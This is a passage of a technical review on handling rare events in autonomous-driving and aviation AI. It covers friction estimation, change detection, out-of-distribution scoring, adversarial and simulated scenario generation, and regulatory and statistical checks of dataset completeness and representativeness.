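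Low-friction driving made up nearly a third of their data, with almost 10 hours on snow or ice and 20 hours on dry or damp roads. They reported that 97.9% of the tree model's slippery predictions were correct, which matches its recognition rates if both classes are equally common. If only 1% of driving were on snow or ice, about two in three slippery predictions would be false at the same recognition rates.

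The recognition rates may be overstated. Hariharan and colleagues cut the tree model's data into periods of 4 seconds, each starting 0.1 seconds after the last, and divided the periods at random between training and testing. A test period could therefore share 97.5% of its data with a training period. They acknowledge this problem, and they assessed the model's results on entirely new drives only by inspection. All the data came from one type of electric car on winter tyres. The researchers excluded wet roads, partly because tyres behave similarly on dry and wet surfaces at low slip.

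The neural network relied most on acceleration signals, which also respond to the quality of the pavement. It may therefore have learned how packed snow shakes a car, in which case it could miss smooth ice. Recordings on ice are easy to obtain in a cold winter, but those in which the tyres reach their limit are much scarcer. Liang and colleagues expect this scarcity to prevent learned estimators from predicting peak friction reliably.

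Cameras can show a surface before the car reaches it. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) used about 22,000 hand-labelled images from New York State's roadside cameras, together with weather data, to recognise six conditions, including snow, wet and dry. Its model correctly classified 81.5% of images from cameras it had not seen in training, which is a stricter test than dividing the images at random. But the model outputs only a category, and μ varies within each one. For example, it could label both asphalt with a thin film of water and wet asphalt with a film of oil as "wet".

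Sensor readings can also become misleading when a car loses grip altogether. On a test section with almost no friction, the two physics-based estimators in *AI-Based Vehicle State Estimation Using Multi-Sensor Perception and Real-World Data* got both the size and the direction of the car's sideways drift wrong. They relied on wheel speeds and steering angles, which no longer indicated how the car was moving.

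### Adding up weak evidence of a change

A single reading may say little about whether a parameter has changed, but a developer can combine many. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, does this with two distributions, f₀ for readings before the change and f₁ for readings after it:

1. Start a running total S at zero.
2. For each new reading x, calculate ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)). This is positive if the reading is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable before.
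3. Add the result to S, and reset S to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold h.

For example, a car might compare its measured deceleration with the value it predicted from the brake pressure. Suppose the prediction error averages 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The logarithm in step 2 then simplifies to x − 0.5. Successive errors of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 give S values of 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3.

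The reset lets the test detect a change quickly. Without it, 10,000 ordinary readings would take S to about −5,000, and after a change S would need another 10,000 readings just to return to zero.

A higher threshold, h, makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) states that the average number of readings before a false alarm is at least e^h. The average delay after a real change is about h/D, according to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence from each reading after the change.

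With h = 13.8, a false alarm occurs at most about once per million readings on average. If D is 0.5, as in the braking example, the test needs about 28 readings to detect the change. If D is 0.01, which corresponds to a shift of only 0.14 standard deviations, it needs about 1,380. A car that takes ten independent readings a second at 20 m/s would travel about 55 m before detecting the larger change and 2.8 km before detecting the smaller one. An ice patch 50 m long would usually end before the test raised an alarm, even if D were 0.5.

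One false alarm per million readings is one per 28 hours of driving, so a fleet of 1,000 cars would have about 36 false alarms an hour. Raising h to 20.7 would reduce this to one every 28 hours for the whole fleet. But the delay would grow by half, to 41 readings with D = 0.5 and 2,070 with D = 0.01.

A better algorithm would not shorten the detection delay much. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the statistician Gary Lorden founded the theory of worst-case detection delay in 1971. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies that theory to text from language models, explains the limit it sets. A detector that averages γ readings between false alarms has to accumulate about ln γ units of evidence before an alarm, and each reading supplies only D. The developer can shorten the delay substantially only by accepting more false alarms or by increasing D, for instance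 with a better sensor or harder braking. During steady cruising on wet or dry asphalt, D is close to zero, so evidence accumulates very slowly.

CUSUM also needs f₁, a model of readings after the change, as the formula in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) shows. If the developer assumes a shift of 1 in the braking example but the real shift is 0.4, each reading changes S by 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average. S keeps falling back to zero, and the test will probably take a very long time to detect the change. The developer can run several tests for shifts of different sizes, but this causes more false alarms. If nobody has recorded the changed state, a physical formula may supply f₁, as it can for braking on ice, but the developer has no f₁ for a change that nobody has listed.

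### Changes in the right response

A developer can detect a change in the inputs by comparing new recordings with old ones, without knowing what the system should have done in any of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the standard term *covariate shift* for a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), that leaves the right response to each input, P(y | x), the same. Its example is a vision system trained on daytime images and used at night. The paper notes that vehicle faults, such as a blurred camera or a program that treats a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius, can have the same effect.

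If only the correct response to a situation changes, the recordings look the same as before. Suppose a city changes the meaning of an existing road marking so that cars must now give way there. Images of the marking have the same distribution before and after, so D is zero for any test that uses only the images. The developer needs labels made under the new rule. More recordings can sometimes help, because they will show other drivers beginning to stop at the marking.

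Some labels require no human work. A car that predicts its deceleration, for example, can measure the true value a moment later. For the road marking, a person has to review recordings, and the CUSUM formula can be used to estimate how long it would take to detect a change. Suppose reviewers check 100 decisions a day and the developer accepts a false alarm about every 100 days, which requires h = 9.2. Detecting a rise in the system's error rate from 1% to 10% then takes about 64 decisions, less than a day's work, while detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,350, or more than three weeks.

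A change in the inputs may be harmless. For example, a new advertising campaign alters thousands of street images without changing how anyone should drive. An alarm based only on inputs is therefore a reason to check the system's performance, but it does not show that performance has worsened.

### Scoring unusual inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unlike the training data each input appears, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Unlike CUSUM, it does not need a model of the changed state. The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence. The classifier gives each class a raw score z and converts these scores into probabilities, e^z/Σe^z. The detector flags an input if the highest probability is low.

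Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same highest probability, 67%, as scores of 12, 11 and 10, because only the differences between scores matter. *Energy* methods use ln Σe^z, summed over the raw scores z, which is 2.4 in the first case and 12.4 in the second, so they also measure how strongly the input matches any class. Both the highest probability and the energy score fail if an unfamiliar object strongly resembles a familiar class.

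Distance methods compare the network's internal representation of an input with its representations of the training records, and flag the input if even the nearest record is far away. The result depends on which features the network has learned to represent. If a pedestrian detector has learned to ignore everything below the ankles, its representation of a scooter rider will be close to those of pedestrians. Reconstruction methods train a separate network to compress and rebuild ordinary inputs, then use the reconstruction error as the score. Developers can also train several networks and flag inputs on which the networks disagree, although networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

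Inputs close to the training data are harder to flag because their scores overlap with those of ordinary inputs. The table shows how detection depends on the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The values are calculated for an idealised detector, assuming both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| Distance between averages | Chance that an unusual input scores higher than an ordinary one | Flagged, with 5% false alarms | Flagged, with 1 false alarm in 100,000 |
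| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76% | 26% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 92% | 64% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 99% | 40% |

At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate gives one false alarm every two seconds, which makes the detector useless to a driver. A rate of one in 100,000 gives about one every three hours. At this lower rate, a detector that scores 92% in the second column flags only about one unusual image in 85. The stricter threshold matters less offline, where the developer can rank an archive by score and review as many recordings as time allows.

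Many edge cases are hard to detect because they are rare combinations of ordinary conditions, and so resemble ordinary data. A detector that examines each part of the scene separately may find nothing unusual.

Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish three reasons a system may not recognise something. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but appears in too few training images. A network may also fail to learn a sign that the data cover, because of the training settings its developers chose. Measuring an image's distance from the training data could reveal the first two problems but would probably miss the third, since the dataset contains similar images. Testing the network on labelled images of that sign would reveal the third problem.

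None of these scores can detect oil on a road if the camera image is identical to that of a clean, dry road, because identical images always receive the same score. The car would need information from another source. Ojala suggests that connected vehicles share friction maps, so a car that had just braked hard on the oil could warn those behind it.

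## Generating rare cases and training on them

A developer who searches a large archive may find only a handful of recordings of each rare event among millions of ordinary ones. Recording more ordinary driving helps very little, but developers can give the rare recordings more weight in training or generate new cases in simulation.

### Why ordinary records teach little about rare events

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of n records and calculates a *gradient* X for each one, which describes how small changes in the weights would change the network's score on that record. It then adjusts the weights according to the average:

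μ₁ = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ

This average estimates the gradient over all driving, and the estimate is less accurate when X varies a lot between records. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, build an argument on this. They divide the records into critical events, which make up a share ρ of the total, and ordinary events, whose gradients average zero. The algorithm could then replace every ordinary gradient with zero and still get the right answer on average:

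μ₂ = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ·Bᵢ, where Bᵢ is 1 for a critical record and 0 for an ordinary one.

The variance of μ₂ is never larger than that of μ₁. To find out how much smaller it is, Liu and Feng assume that X² is independent of whether a record is critical, so the average of X²B is ρ times the average of X². Writing E for an average and μ for the true gradient, they get

Var(XB) = ρE(X²) − μ² ≤ ρ(E(X²) − μ²) = ρVar(X).

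The variance of μ₁ is therefore at least 1/ρ times that of μ₂. Suppose one record in 10,000 is critical and has a gradient of 1, while each ordinary record has a gradient of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In a batch of a million records, the critical ones add about 100 to the sum. The ordinary ones add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1,000, which is much larger than the critical records' contribution. If the algorithm ignores the ordinary records, the sum averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 10, so its variance is about 10,000 times smaller.

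The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the network already handles ordinary driving so well that every ordinary gradient is zero, then X and XB are the same for every record. The two estimators are therefore identical, and the ratio of their variances is 1. Learning is still difficult, but only because few records carry information. A batch of 1,000 records has a 90% chance of containing no critical event.

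To estimate the gradient to within about 10%, the algorithm needs a million records if the ordinary gradients are all zero, but 10 billion if they are +1 or −1. The number of records needed grows as 1/ρ in the first case and as 1/ρ² in the second.

Liu and Feng defend the assumption by arguing that networks start with random weights, so early gradients may vary regardless of the event. But at that stage the network is also learning to drive from ordinary records, so their gradients don't have the zero average that the argument requires. Later the average does approach zero, but the individual gradients may shrink too. They can remain large if the labels are inconsistent, for example because drivers choose different speeds in identical situations. The factor of 1/ρ is therefore better treated as a bad case than a typical one.

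Training only on critical events is risky even when the gradients from ordinary driving average zero at the start. Each training step changes the weights, so the network may get worse at ordinary driving, and the training set has no ordinary records to correct it. A developer should keep some ordinary driving in the training set and test on ordinary driving separately.

Liu and Feng want the critical set to include near misses as well as crashes, so that the network learns from both successes and failures. They would leave out the part of a crash recording before the danger develops.

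*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) describes a way to select such records automatically. The method counts how often human drivers use each combination of acceleration and turning rate, and gives rare combinations a high score. It scores a whole scenario by the 95th percentile of its moments' scores, which keeps the events leading up to a swerve together with the swerve. However, it would give a low score to a recording of a driver who stops gently at a green light because a police officer signals them to, since the stop is ordinary even though the situation is rare.

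### Why developers simulate

Simulation can produce new cases, whereas giving ten existing recordings more weight in training adds no information. Simulation is also often the only ethical way to get collision data. The team that staged scenes with people on the railway in Görlitz had to keep the locomotive moving away from them, but a simulation can include a person stepping in front of a train travelling at any speed.

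A simulator also provides exact labels, such as the friction coefficient μ at every point of the road, even where it can't be inferred from the camera image. The developer can replay the same emergency with different responses.

The simplest approach is to vary the simulator's parameters, such as friction, the position of the sun and when a pedestrian steps out. But ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion combinations, and most random combinations are harmless because the pedestrian and the car never come close. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to generate dangerous cases directly.

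### Adversarial road users

One approach starts with a recorded scene and changes the path of a nearby vehicle so that it endangers the car in training. Researchers describe this as a game:

max over θ, min over ψ, of J(θ, ψ)

J is the car's expected total score, with rewards for progress and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. Training adjusts the car's weights θ to raise J and the attacker's weights ψ to lower it.

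*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a version called ADV-0, in which the attacker keeps learning as the car improves. A generator trained on real traffic proposes several paths for the other vehicle. The software uses recent drives to estimate the car's score J against each path, then chooses a path with probability proportional to e^(−J/τ), which favors paths where the car scores low. It also trains the generator to produce more of these paths.

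The setting τ controls how strongly the attacker prefers the most damaging path. If one path lowers the car's score by 0.2 more than another, the attacker is 7.4 times as likely to choose it at τ = 0.1, but only 1.04 times as likely at τ = 5. The best results came at τ = 0.1. At lower values, the attacker overwhelmed the car early in training, while τ = 5 produced little more than random variation.

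The paper compares training methods across six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic. Cars trained only on unmodified recordings crashed in 32.0% of tests on average, compared with 27.9% for cars trained with CAT, an earlier adversarial method, and 24.0% for cars trained with ADV-0. In tests on unmodified recordings alone, the crash rate fell from 20.9% to 15.9%.

The researchers also tested the car on risky scenes from real driving logs. These scenes are closer to real danger than generated attacks, but they were still replayed in a simulator. When the traffic reacted to the car, the shortest time to collision averaged 0.99 seconds after training with ADV-0 and 0.59 seconds after training on unmodified recordings. When the traffic did not react, a simpler attack method gave a slightly longer time than ADV-0, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

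An attacker that makes crashes unavoidable can stop the car from learning. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that adversarial training can eliminate the useful gradient and leave the car with an overly cautious policy. Suppose a vehicle pulls out and stops 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s on dry asphalt, with no room to steer around it. Even with full braking, the car hits it at about 16 m/s. If the simulator gives every collision the same penalty, braking and not braking earn the same score, so the car can't learn which is better. It may instead learn to drive so slowly that the situation rarely arises.

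### Scenarios based on crash records

An attacker that only tries to cause collisions may behave unlike any real driver. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) use real crashes to choose more realistic attacks. They selected 144 crash scenarios from about 1,000 roadside videos and used existing vision software to estimate the paths of 385 road users. They first trained a network on ordinary driving to represent similar behaviour with similar lists of numbers, then trained it further on the crashes. For each scene, a generator proposes 32 paths for the attacker. RCG keeps the six that come closest to the car, then chooses the one that most resembles known unsafe behaviour.

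Because there were so few crashes, the network easily memorised them. When Stoler and colleagues trained all its weights on the crash data, it performed worse on other cases, so they froze most of the weights and trained only a small added part.

They added this selection step to CAT and to another adversarial method, SEAL, and trained simulated cars with each version. The table gives the average results over seven sets of test scenarios:

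| Training | Completed the route safely | Crashed | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with crash records | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with crash records | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

The reported average improvement of 9.2% is relative, or three or four percentage points in absolute terms. Using crash records barely changed the crash rate. Most of the gain came from cars staying on the road, which matters because both original methods had taught cars to avoid other vehicles partly by leaving it.

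Five of the seven test sets contained generated attacks. On the set of difficult but unmodified recordings, SEAL's success rate was 36.5% with or without crash records. Even on ordinary recordings, the best of these cars completed only 55.5% of routes safely, so the results may not apply to a system that already drives well.

*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses crash knowledge to plan collisions involving several vehicles. One vehicle causes the collision, and up to two others block the target car's escape. These scenarios caused a crash in 92.6% of cases when the target car followed its recorded path. This figure measures how well the attacks work against a car that cannot react, not whether training on them makes a car safer. Wang and colleagues note that methods based on crash data depend on how much data there is and how well it covers rare cases.

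### Working backwards from a collision

Searching forwards for a crash is inefficient because most paths don't lead to one. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, start with the collision and generate the events before it. Their method, COSTER, works as follows:

1. A network trained on recorded traffic predicts where vehicles are likely to be at each moment, and at what speeds.
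2. The software chooses the moment when the predicted speeds around the target car vary most.
3. It inserts a new vehicle at a plausible position and moves it until it touches the target.
4. A second network generates the new vehicle's path backwards in time, taking account of the surrounding traffic at each step.
5. The software groups the resulting paths, keeps representative ones and adjusts them to be physically feasible.

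COSTER produced a collision from 74% of the recorded scenes, compared with about 9% for CAT and SEAL, which can only alter vehicles already present. The choice of collision position was important. An earlier backward method, Adv-BMT, placed the new vehicle at random, and 62% of its paths left the road, compared with 10% for COSTER. When Kim and Choi combined random placement with their own path generator, 52% of the paths still left the road.

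They then trained simulated cars on 1,000 scenarios from each method and tested them on risky scenes from real recordings:

| Training scenarios | Collision rate on risky scenes |
| --- | --- |
| Unmodified recordings | 0.32 |
| CAT | 0.33 |
| SEAL | 0.27 |
| Adv-BMT | 0.38 |
| COSTER, one path per collision | 0.24 |
| COSTER, five paths per collision | 0.22 |

With five paths per collision, the share of routes completed rose from 0.30 to 0.41, so refusing to drive does not explain the lower collision rate. The collision rate on ordinary scenes also fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

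Adv-BMT's results show that training on generated crashes can make a car drive worse, and the results for CAT vary between papers. CAT reduced crashes in the ADV-0 experiments and in those of Stoler and colleagues, but not in the tests by Kim and Choi. All three teams used the MetaDrive simulator with scenes from the same Waymo dataset, and each found its own method best. A published improvement therefore may not carry over to a different car or learning algorithm, and a developer would need to test whether it does.

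COSTER generates only collisions between vehicles. Kim and Choi acknowledge that it may also miss dangers when nearby vehicles travel at similar speeds. For example, a stopped car may be just as dangerous on a quiet road where everyone drives at the same speed, but the software would tend to choose a busier moment.

### Self-play

In self-play, every car in the simulation uses the same learned driving policy. As the policy improves, the cars create new situations for one another, so nobody has to design the attacks.

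*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) made self-play practical for cars that drive from camera images. Its simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles and people as boxes and can process about 50,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. The researchers first trained a small teacher network, which receives exact positions instead of images, for 25 billion steps. A larger student network then drove from the simple images, and the teacher supplied the path it would have taken from each situation the student reached. Finally, the researchers adapted the student to real camera images using matched pairs of real and simulated scenes.

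They tested the student in HUGSIM, which reconstructs real scenes in photographic detail. The comparison model had the same design but learned by imitating human drivers. HUGSIM's score combines several measures of driving quality, and higher is better:

| Difficulty | Imitation | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
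| Overall | 35.7 | 38.5 |

Almost all of the improvement came from scenes of medium difficulty. Self-play did much worse in the extreme scenes, where other vehicles are most aggressive. Rowe and colleagues explain that the imitation model tends to drive fast and so outruns attackers, while the self-play model gives way and gets stuck. Across all scenes, the imitation model averaged 5.27 m/s in collisions and the self-play model 1.95 m/s. At the same mass, the higher speed means about seven times the kinetic energy, so the score alone isn't enough to judge which model is safer.

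Pedestrians and cyclists in Gigapixel repeat their recorded movements. Self-play can therefore create new encounters between vehicles, but not new movements by pedestrians or cyclists, such as a child running into the road.

### Generative world models

A *world model* is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, including how it will respond to the car's actions. Some world models generate camera images directly, so developers don't have to build or animate each object by hand.

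Waymo (2026) describes a world model that it adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model. Waymo's version generates both camera images and LiDAR data, and the company says it can simulate events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses these simulated worlds to train on edge cases.

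Waymo's main argument is that Genie 3 adds information its own cars haven't collected. A spokeswoman told TTNews that traditional simulation is limited by the data a company collects on the road. Genie 3 also learned from a large and varied set of videos, so Waymo can combine knowledge of elephants from those videos with knowledge of roads from its own cars. This could help even a very large fleet. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* puts Waymo's real driverless driving at nearly 200 million miles. In the earlier example with 10,000 kinds of rare event, a fleet would still have missed about 1,350 of them after that distance.

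A car trained on generated video of an elephant may not respond correctly to a real one. The video may accurately show what an elephant looks like but not how it reacts to an approaching car. A generated icy road can also look convincing while the simulated car grips it too well, because videos seldom record friction.

*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026), a survey of driving world models, describes gradual drift and invented content as common problems in long simulations. These models often use their own output as the next input, so mistakes accumulate. For example, if a generated vehicle moves 0.5 m/s too fast, it is 5 m out of place after ten seconds. Zeng and Dong also warn that more realistic images do not necessarily make the resulting driving safer.

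### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator can vary only what its developers or its training data put into it. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Gigapixel cannot represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting. Training a car in it for another billion steps would not prepare the car for any of these, just as collecting more examples of painted road signs would not cover electronic ones.

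A simulator can also include a condition but model it incorrectly. Suppose it gives ice a friction coefficient of 0.3 instead of 0.1. A car trained in it will predict that it can stop from 20 m/s in 68 m, when it needs 204 m. More simulated stops would make it more confident in the wrong distance. Developers can protect against this by training with a range of friction values and comparing some simulated stops with measured ones, but only if they know that friction matters.

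Simulated images also differ from real ones. When Rowe and colleagues adapted a simpler version of their student to real cameras, they trained it to produce similar internal representations for matching real and simulated scenes. This step raised its HUGSIM score from 18.5 to 33.2. The equivalent imitation model scored 20.7, so self-play gave no advantage without this step.

Generators can also produce only a few kinds of case, a failure known as *mode collapse*. An attacker that finds one reliable way to cause a crash may keep repeating it, so the car learns to handle that attack but may remain vulnerable to others. Kim and Choi measured variety by the spread of collision points around the target car. The standard deviation was 86° for COSTER but only 30° for Adv-BMT, whose scenarios also produced the worst-performing car. Developers should therefore count the different crash mechanisms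 in a generated dataset, because a thousand scenes may all contain the same cut-in.

The ADV-0 paper offers a mathematical link between simulation and real driving. It assumes that real traffic stays close to the recorded traffic and derives a lower bound on the car's score there:

real score ≥ score against the attacker − [γ√2/(1 − γ)]·V·√D

V is the highest attainable score, γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before it, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker's behaviour and ordinary traffic. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the factor in square brackets is 140. Even a small divergence of D = 0.01 subtracts 14 times the highest attainable score, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. The experiments provide better evidence, but they measured the car's driving only in simulation.

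### Correcting for over-sampling

Adding many rare cases to a training set also raises the probability the system assigns to them. Suppose an event occurs once in a million situations, and a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of examples with and without it. The classifier learns to estimate probabilities as if the event happened half the time.

The developer can correct its output using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If π is the event's real frequency and s its share of the training set, then

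real odds = model odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [s/(1 − s)].

With s = 0.5, the last term is 1. An output of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying these by one in a million gives odds of 0.000099, or a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

| Model's output after training on equal shares | Real probability of a one-in-a-million event |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.9999 | about 1 in 100 |
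| 0.999999 | about 1 in 2 |

The correction can change what the car should do. If a crash would cost €5 million, the expected loss without braking is €500 at the corrected probability of 1 in 10,000, but €4.95 million at the uncorrected 0.99. If emergency braking would prevent the crash but has an expected cost of €1,000 from the risk of being hit from behind, braking is worthwhile only at the uncorrected probability. A car that used uncorrected outputs would therefore brake for many false alarms.

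A driving policy that outputs only steering and braking has no probability to correct after training. Developers can instead weight each training record by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the training set. This restores the original balance, so rare events again have very little influence. If developers want crashes to count for more because they do more harm, it is clearer to increase the penalty for a crash directly than to let the number of generated scenes determine it.

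The odds correction also assumes that both the rare and the ordinary examples in the training set resemble real ones. Synthetic data can easily violate this assumption. If every collision in the dataset comes from a simulator and every ordinary scene from a real camera, the classifier can learn to recognise simulated images. It might then output 0.01 for an imminent real collision, and no adjustment of the odds would fix that. Including ordinary scenes from the same simulator makes this shortcut less useful. Testing on a few real recordings of the rare event, kept out of training, can show whether the classifier still relies on it.

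## Judging whether a dataset is complete

A dataset is complete if nothing required is missing, and representative if conditions occur in realistic proportions. Laws and standards call for both but mostly leave developers to decide how to measure them.

### What the rules require

The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, sets requirements for the training, validation and testing data of AI systems classed as high-risk. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. They must also take account of the place and setting in which the system will operate, so recordings from Phoenix alone would be a poor basis for a car sold in Helsinki. The article sets no numerical thresholds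 for these requirements.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, originally due in August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components for managing road traffic. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

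Article 10 does not become directly binding on the developer of a self-driving car on either date. The EU's laws on approving cars and trains are listed in Section B of Annex I, and the amended Act, as published on EUR-Lex, applies only a few of its articles to products under that section, not including Article 10. The European Parliament and Council expect the laws for each sector to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course" and, for aviation, require the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes certain rules about AI safety components.

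EASA's 2024 concept paper is more specific. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, summarise the parts that concern completeness and representativeness:

| EASA item | What it asks for |
| --- | --- |
| DA-04 | Written quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and a traceable origin |
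| DM-07-2 | Evidence that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs, for example from a chi-squared test |
| DM-08 | A check that the test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) |
| LM-16 | Coverage of the ODD's parameters in pairs |

EASA doesn't set numerical thresholds for representativeness. Another aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in preparation when Cappi and colleagues used it to plan their runway dataset. It also calls for completeness and representativeness. Cappi and colleagues point out that the right distribution can depend on the airport, because Toulouse and Montreal, for example, have different weather. A dataset could match the average weather of the two cities and still contain too few examples of snow in Montreal.

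The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety for road vehicles, in December 2024. The specification, which is not a law, defines a separate life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and requirements through to maintenance.

### Choosing a target distribution

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a way to calculate whether a dataset meets EASA's requirement for representativeness. For each parameter, engineers choose a *target distribution*, which states how often each value should occur, and compare the dataset with it. The team tried this on simulated encounters for the aircraft collision-avoidance system described earlier, which uses separate neural networks for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres.

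Developers should base the target distribution for each parameter on real-world data if possible, and otherwise on a representative simulation. If neither exists, they can assume a standard distribution on physical grounds, or rely on experts and existing standards. If none of these is possible, they should mark the parameter as undefined. In every case, they should record the source and their reasons.

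Real-world data are the best source for common values but can mislead for rare ones. Suppose a developer derives the target distribution for road friction from the same fleet that collected the training data, and the fleet never drove on ice. The target then gives ice a probability of zero, and the dataset matches it. An independent source, such as road-temperature records from a weather service, would at least show that ice occurs.

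### Why the chi-squared test failed

The chi-squared test divides a parameter's range into k bins and compares the number of records in each bin, Oᵢ, with the number expected. If the dataset has n records and the target gives bin i a probability of pᵢ, the expected number is npᵢ, and the test calculates

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − npᵢ)² / (npᵢ).

If χ² is so large that it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, the test rejects the dataset.

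For example, suppose half of all intruding aircraft in the target approach from the left, but 50.1% of those in the dataset do. With 10,000 records, χ² is 0.04, far below the limit of 3.84 for two bins. With 2 million records in the same proportions, χ² is 8, so the test rejects the dataset because the larger sample makes the same trivial mismatch statistically detectable.

In Stefani and colleagues' dataset of 1.97 million rows, the test rejected even the time remaining until the two aircraft are closest, a parameter that matched its target almost exactly. An earlier joint report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had also found that the test could reject data that looked like a good match on a graph.

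Besides the size of the dataset, dependence between rows may also be a reason. The test assumes that rows are independent, but these are successive moments of simulated encounters, and neighbouring rows are nearly identical.

### Measuring the size of a mismatch

The DLR team replaced the test with two measures that do not grow with the number of records. *Cramér's V* is calculated from χ²:

V = √(χ²/n).

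It is 0.002 in the left-and-right example, whether the dataset has 10,000 records or 2 million. The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of the dataset's records that fall in bin i. A bin adds most to D when the target expects many records there and the dataset has few. If it has none, qᵢ is zero and D is infinite. To keep the result finite, Stefani and colleagues replace the zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶ and rescale the shares so that they still add up to 1.

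They then grade both results:

| Grade | Divergence D | Cramér's V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

These limits come from statistical conventions, not from studies of accidents, and Stefani and colleagues describe them as engineering guidance. They want stricter limits for parameters that matter more for safety, but have not yet set any.

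A parameter must first have at least one record in every bin. Its grades count only if it does, and both must be acceptable, for example "good" or better.

### Results for collision avoidance

Four of the eight parameters passed:

| Network and parameter | Bins with data | D | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical: difference in altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Vertical: own rate of climb or descent | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
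| Vertical: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: bearing of the other aircraft | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Horizontal: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Horizontal: speed of the other aircraft | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
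| Horizontal: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Checking the range of the data is not enough. The altitude data span 93% of the permitted range and fill nearly 90% of the bins, but most records are within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads them across 2,800 feet in each direction.

The target may be wrong here, though. Stefani and colleagues chose it using expert judgement, and they acknowledge that real encounters also cluster at small differences in altitude. A failing grade can therefore result from a problem with either the data or the target.

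A dataset can also get a good grade whatever kinds of encounter it contains. The target for time to closest approach is uniform because a simulator that records at a fixed rate during a steady approach produces roughly the same number of rows for each second. The data match that target largely because of how the simulator recorded them.

The two measures disagree about altitude difference, climb rate and bearing. Stefani and colleagues attribute this to empty bins, which inflate the divergence. Empty bins cannot be the main reason for the disagreement about bearing, where fewer than 1% of the bins are empty. One empty bin in 100 would add only about 0.09 to a score of 1.12.

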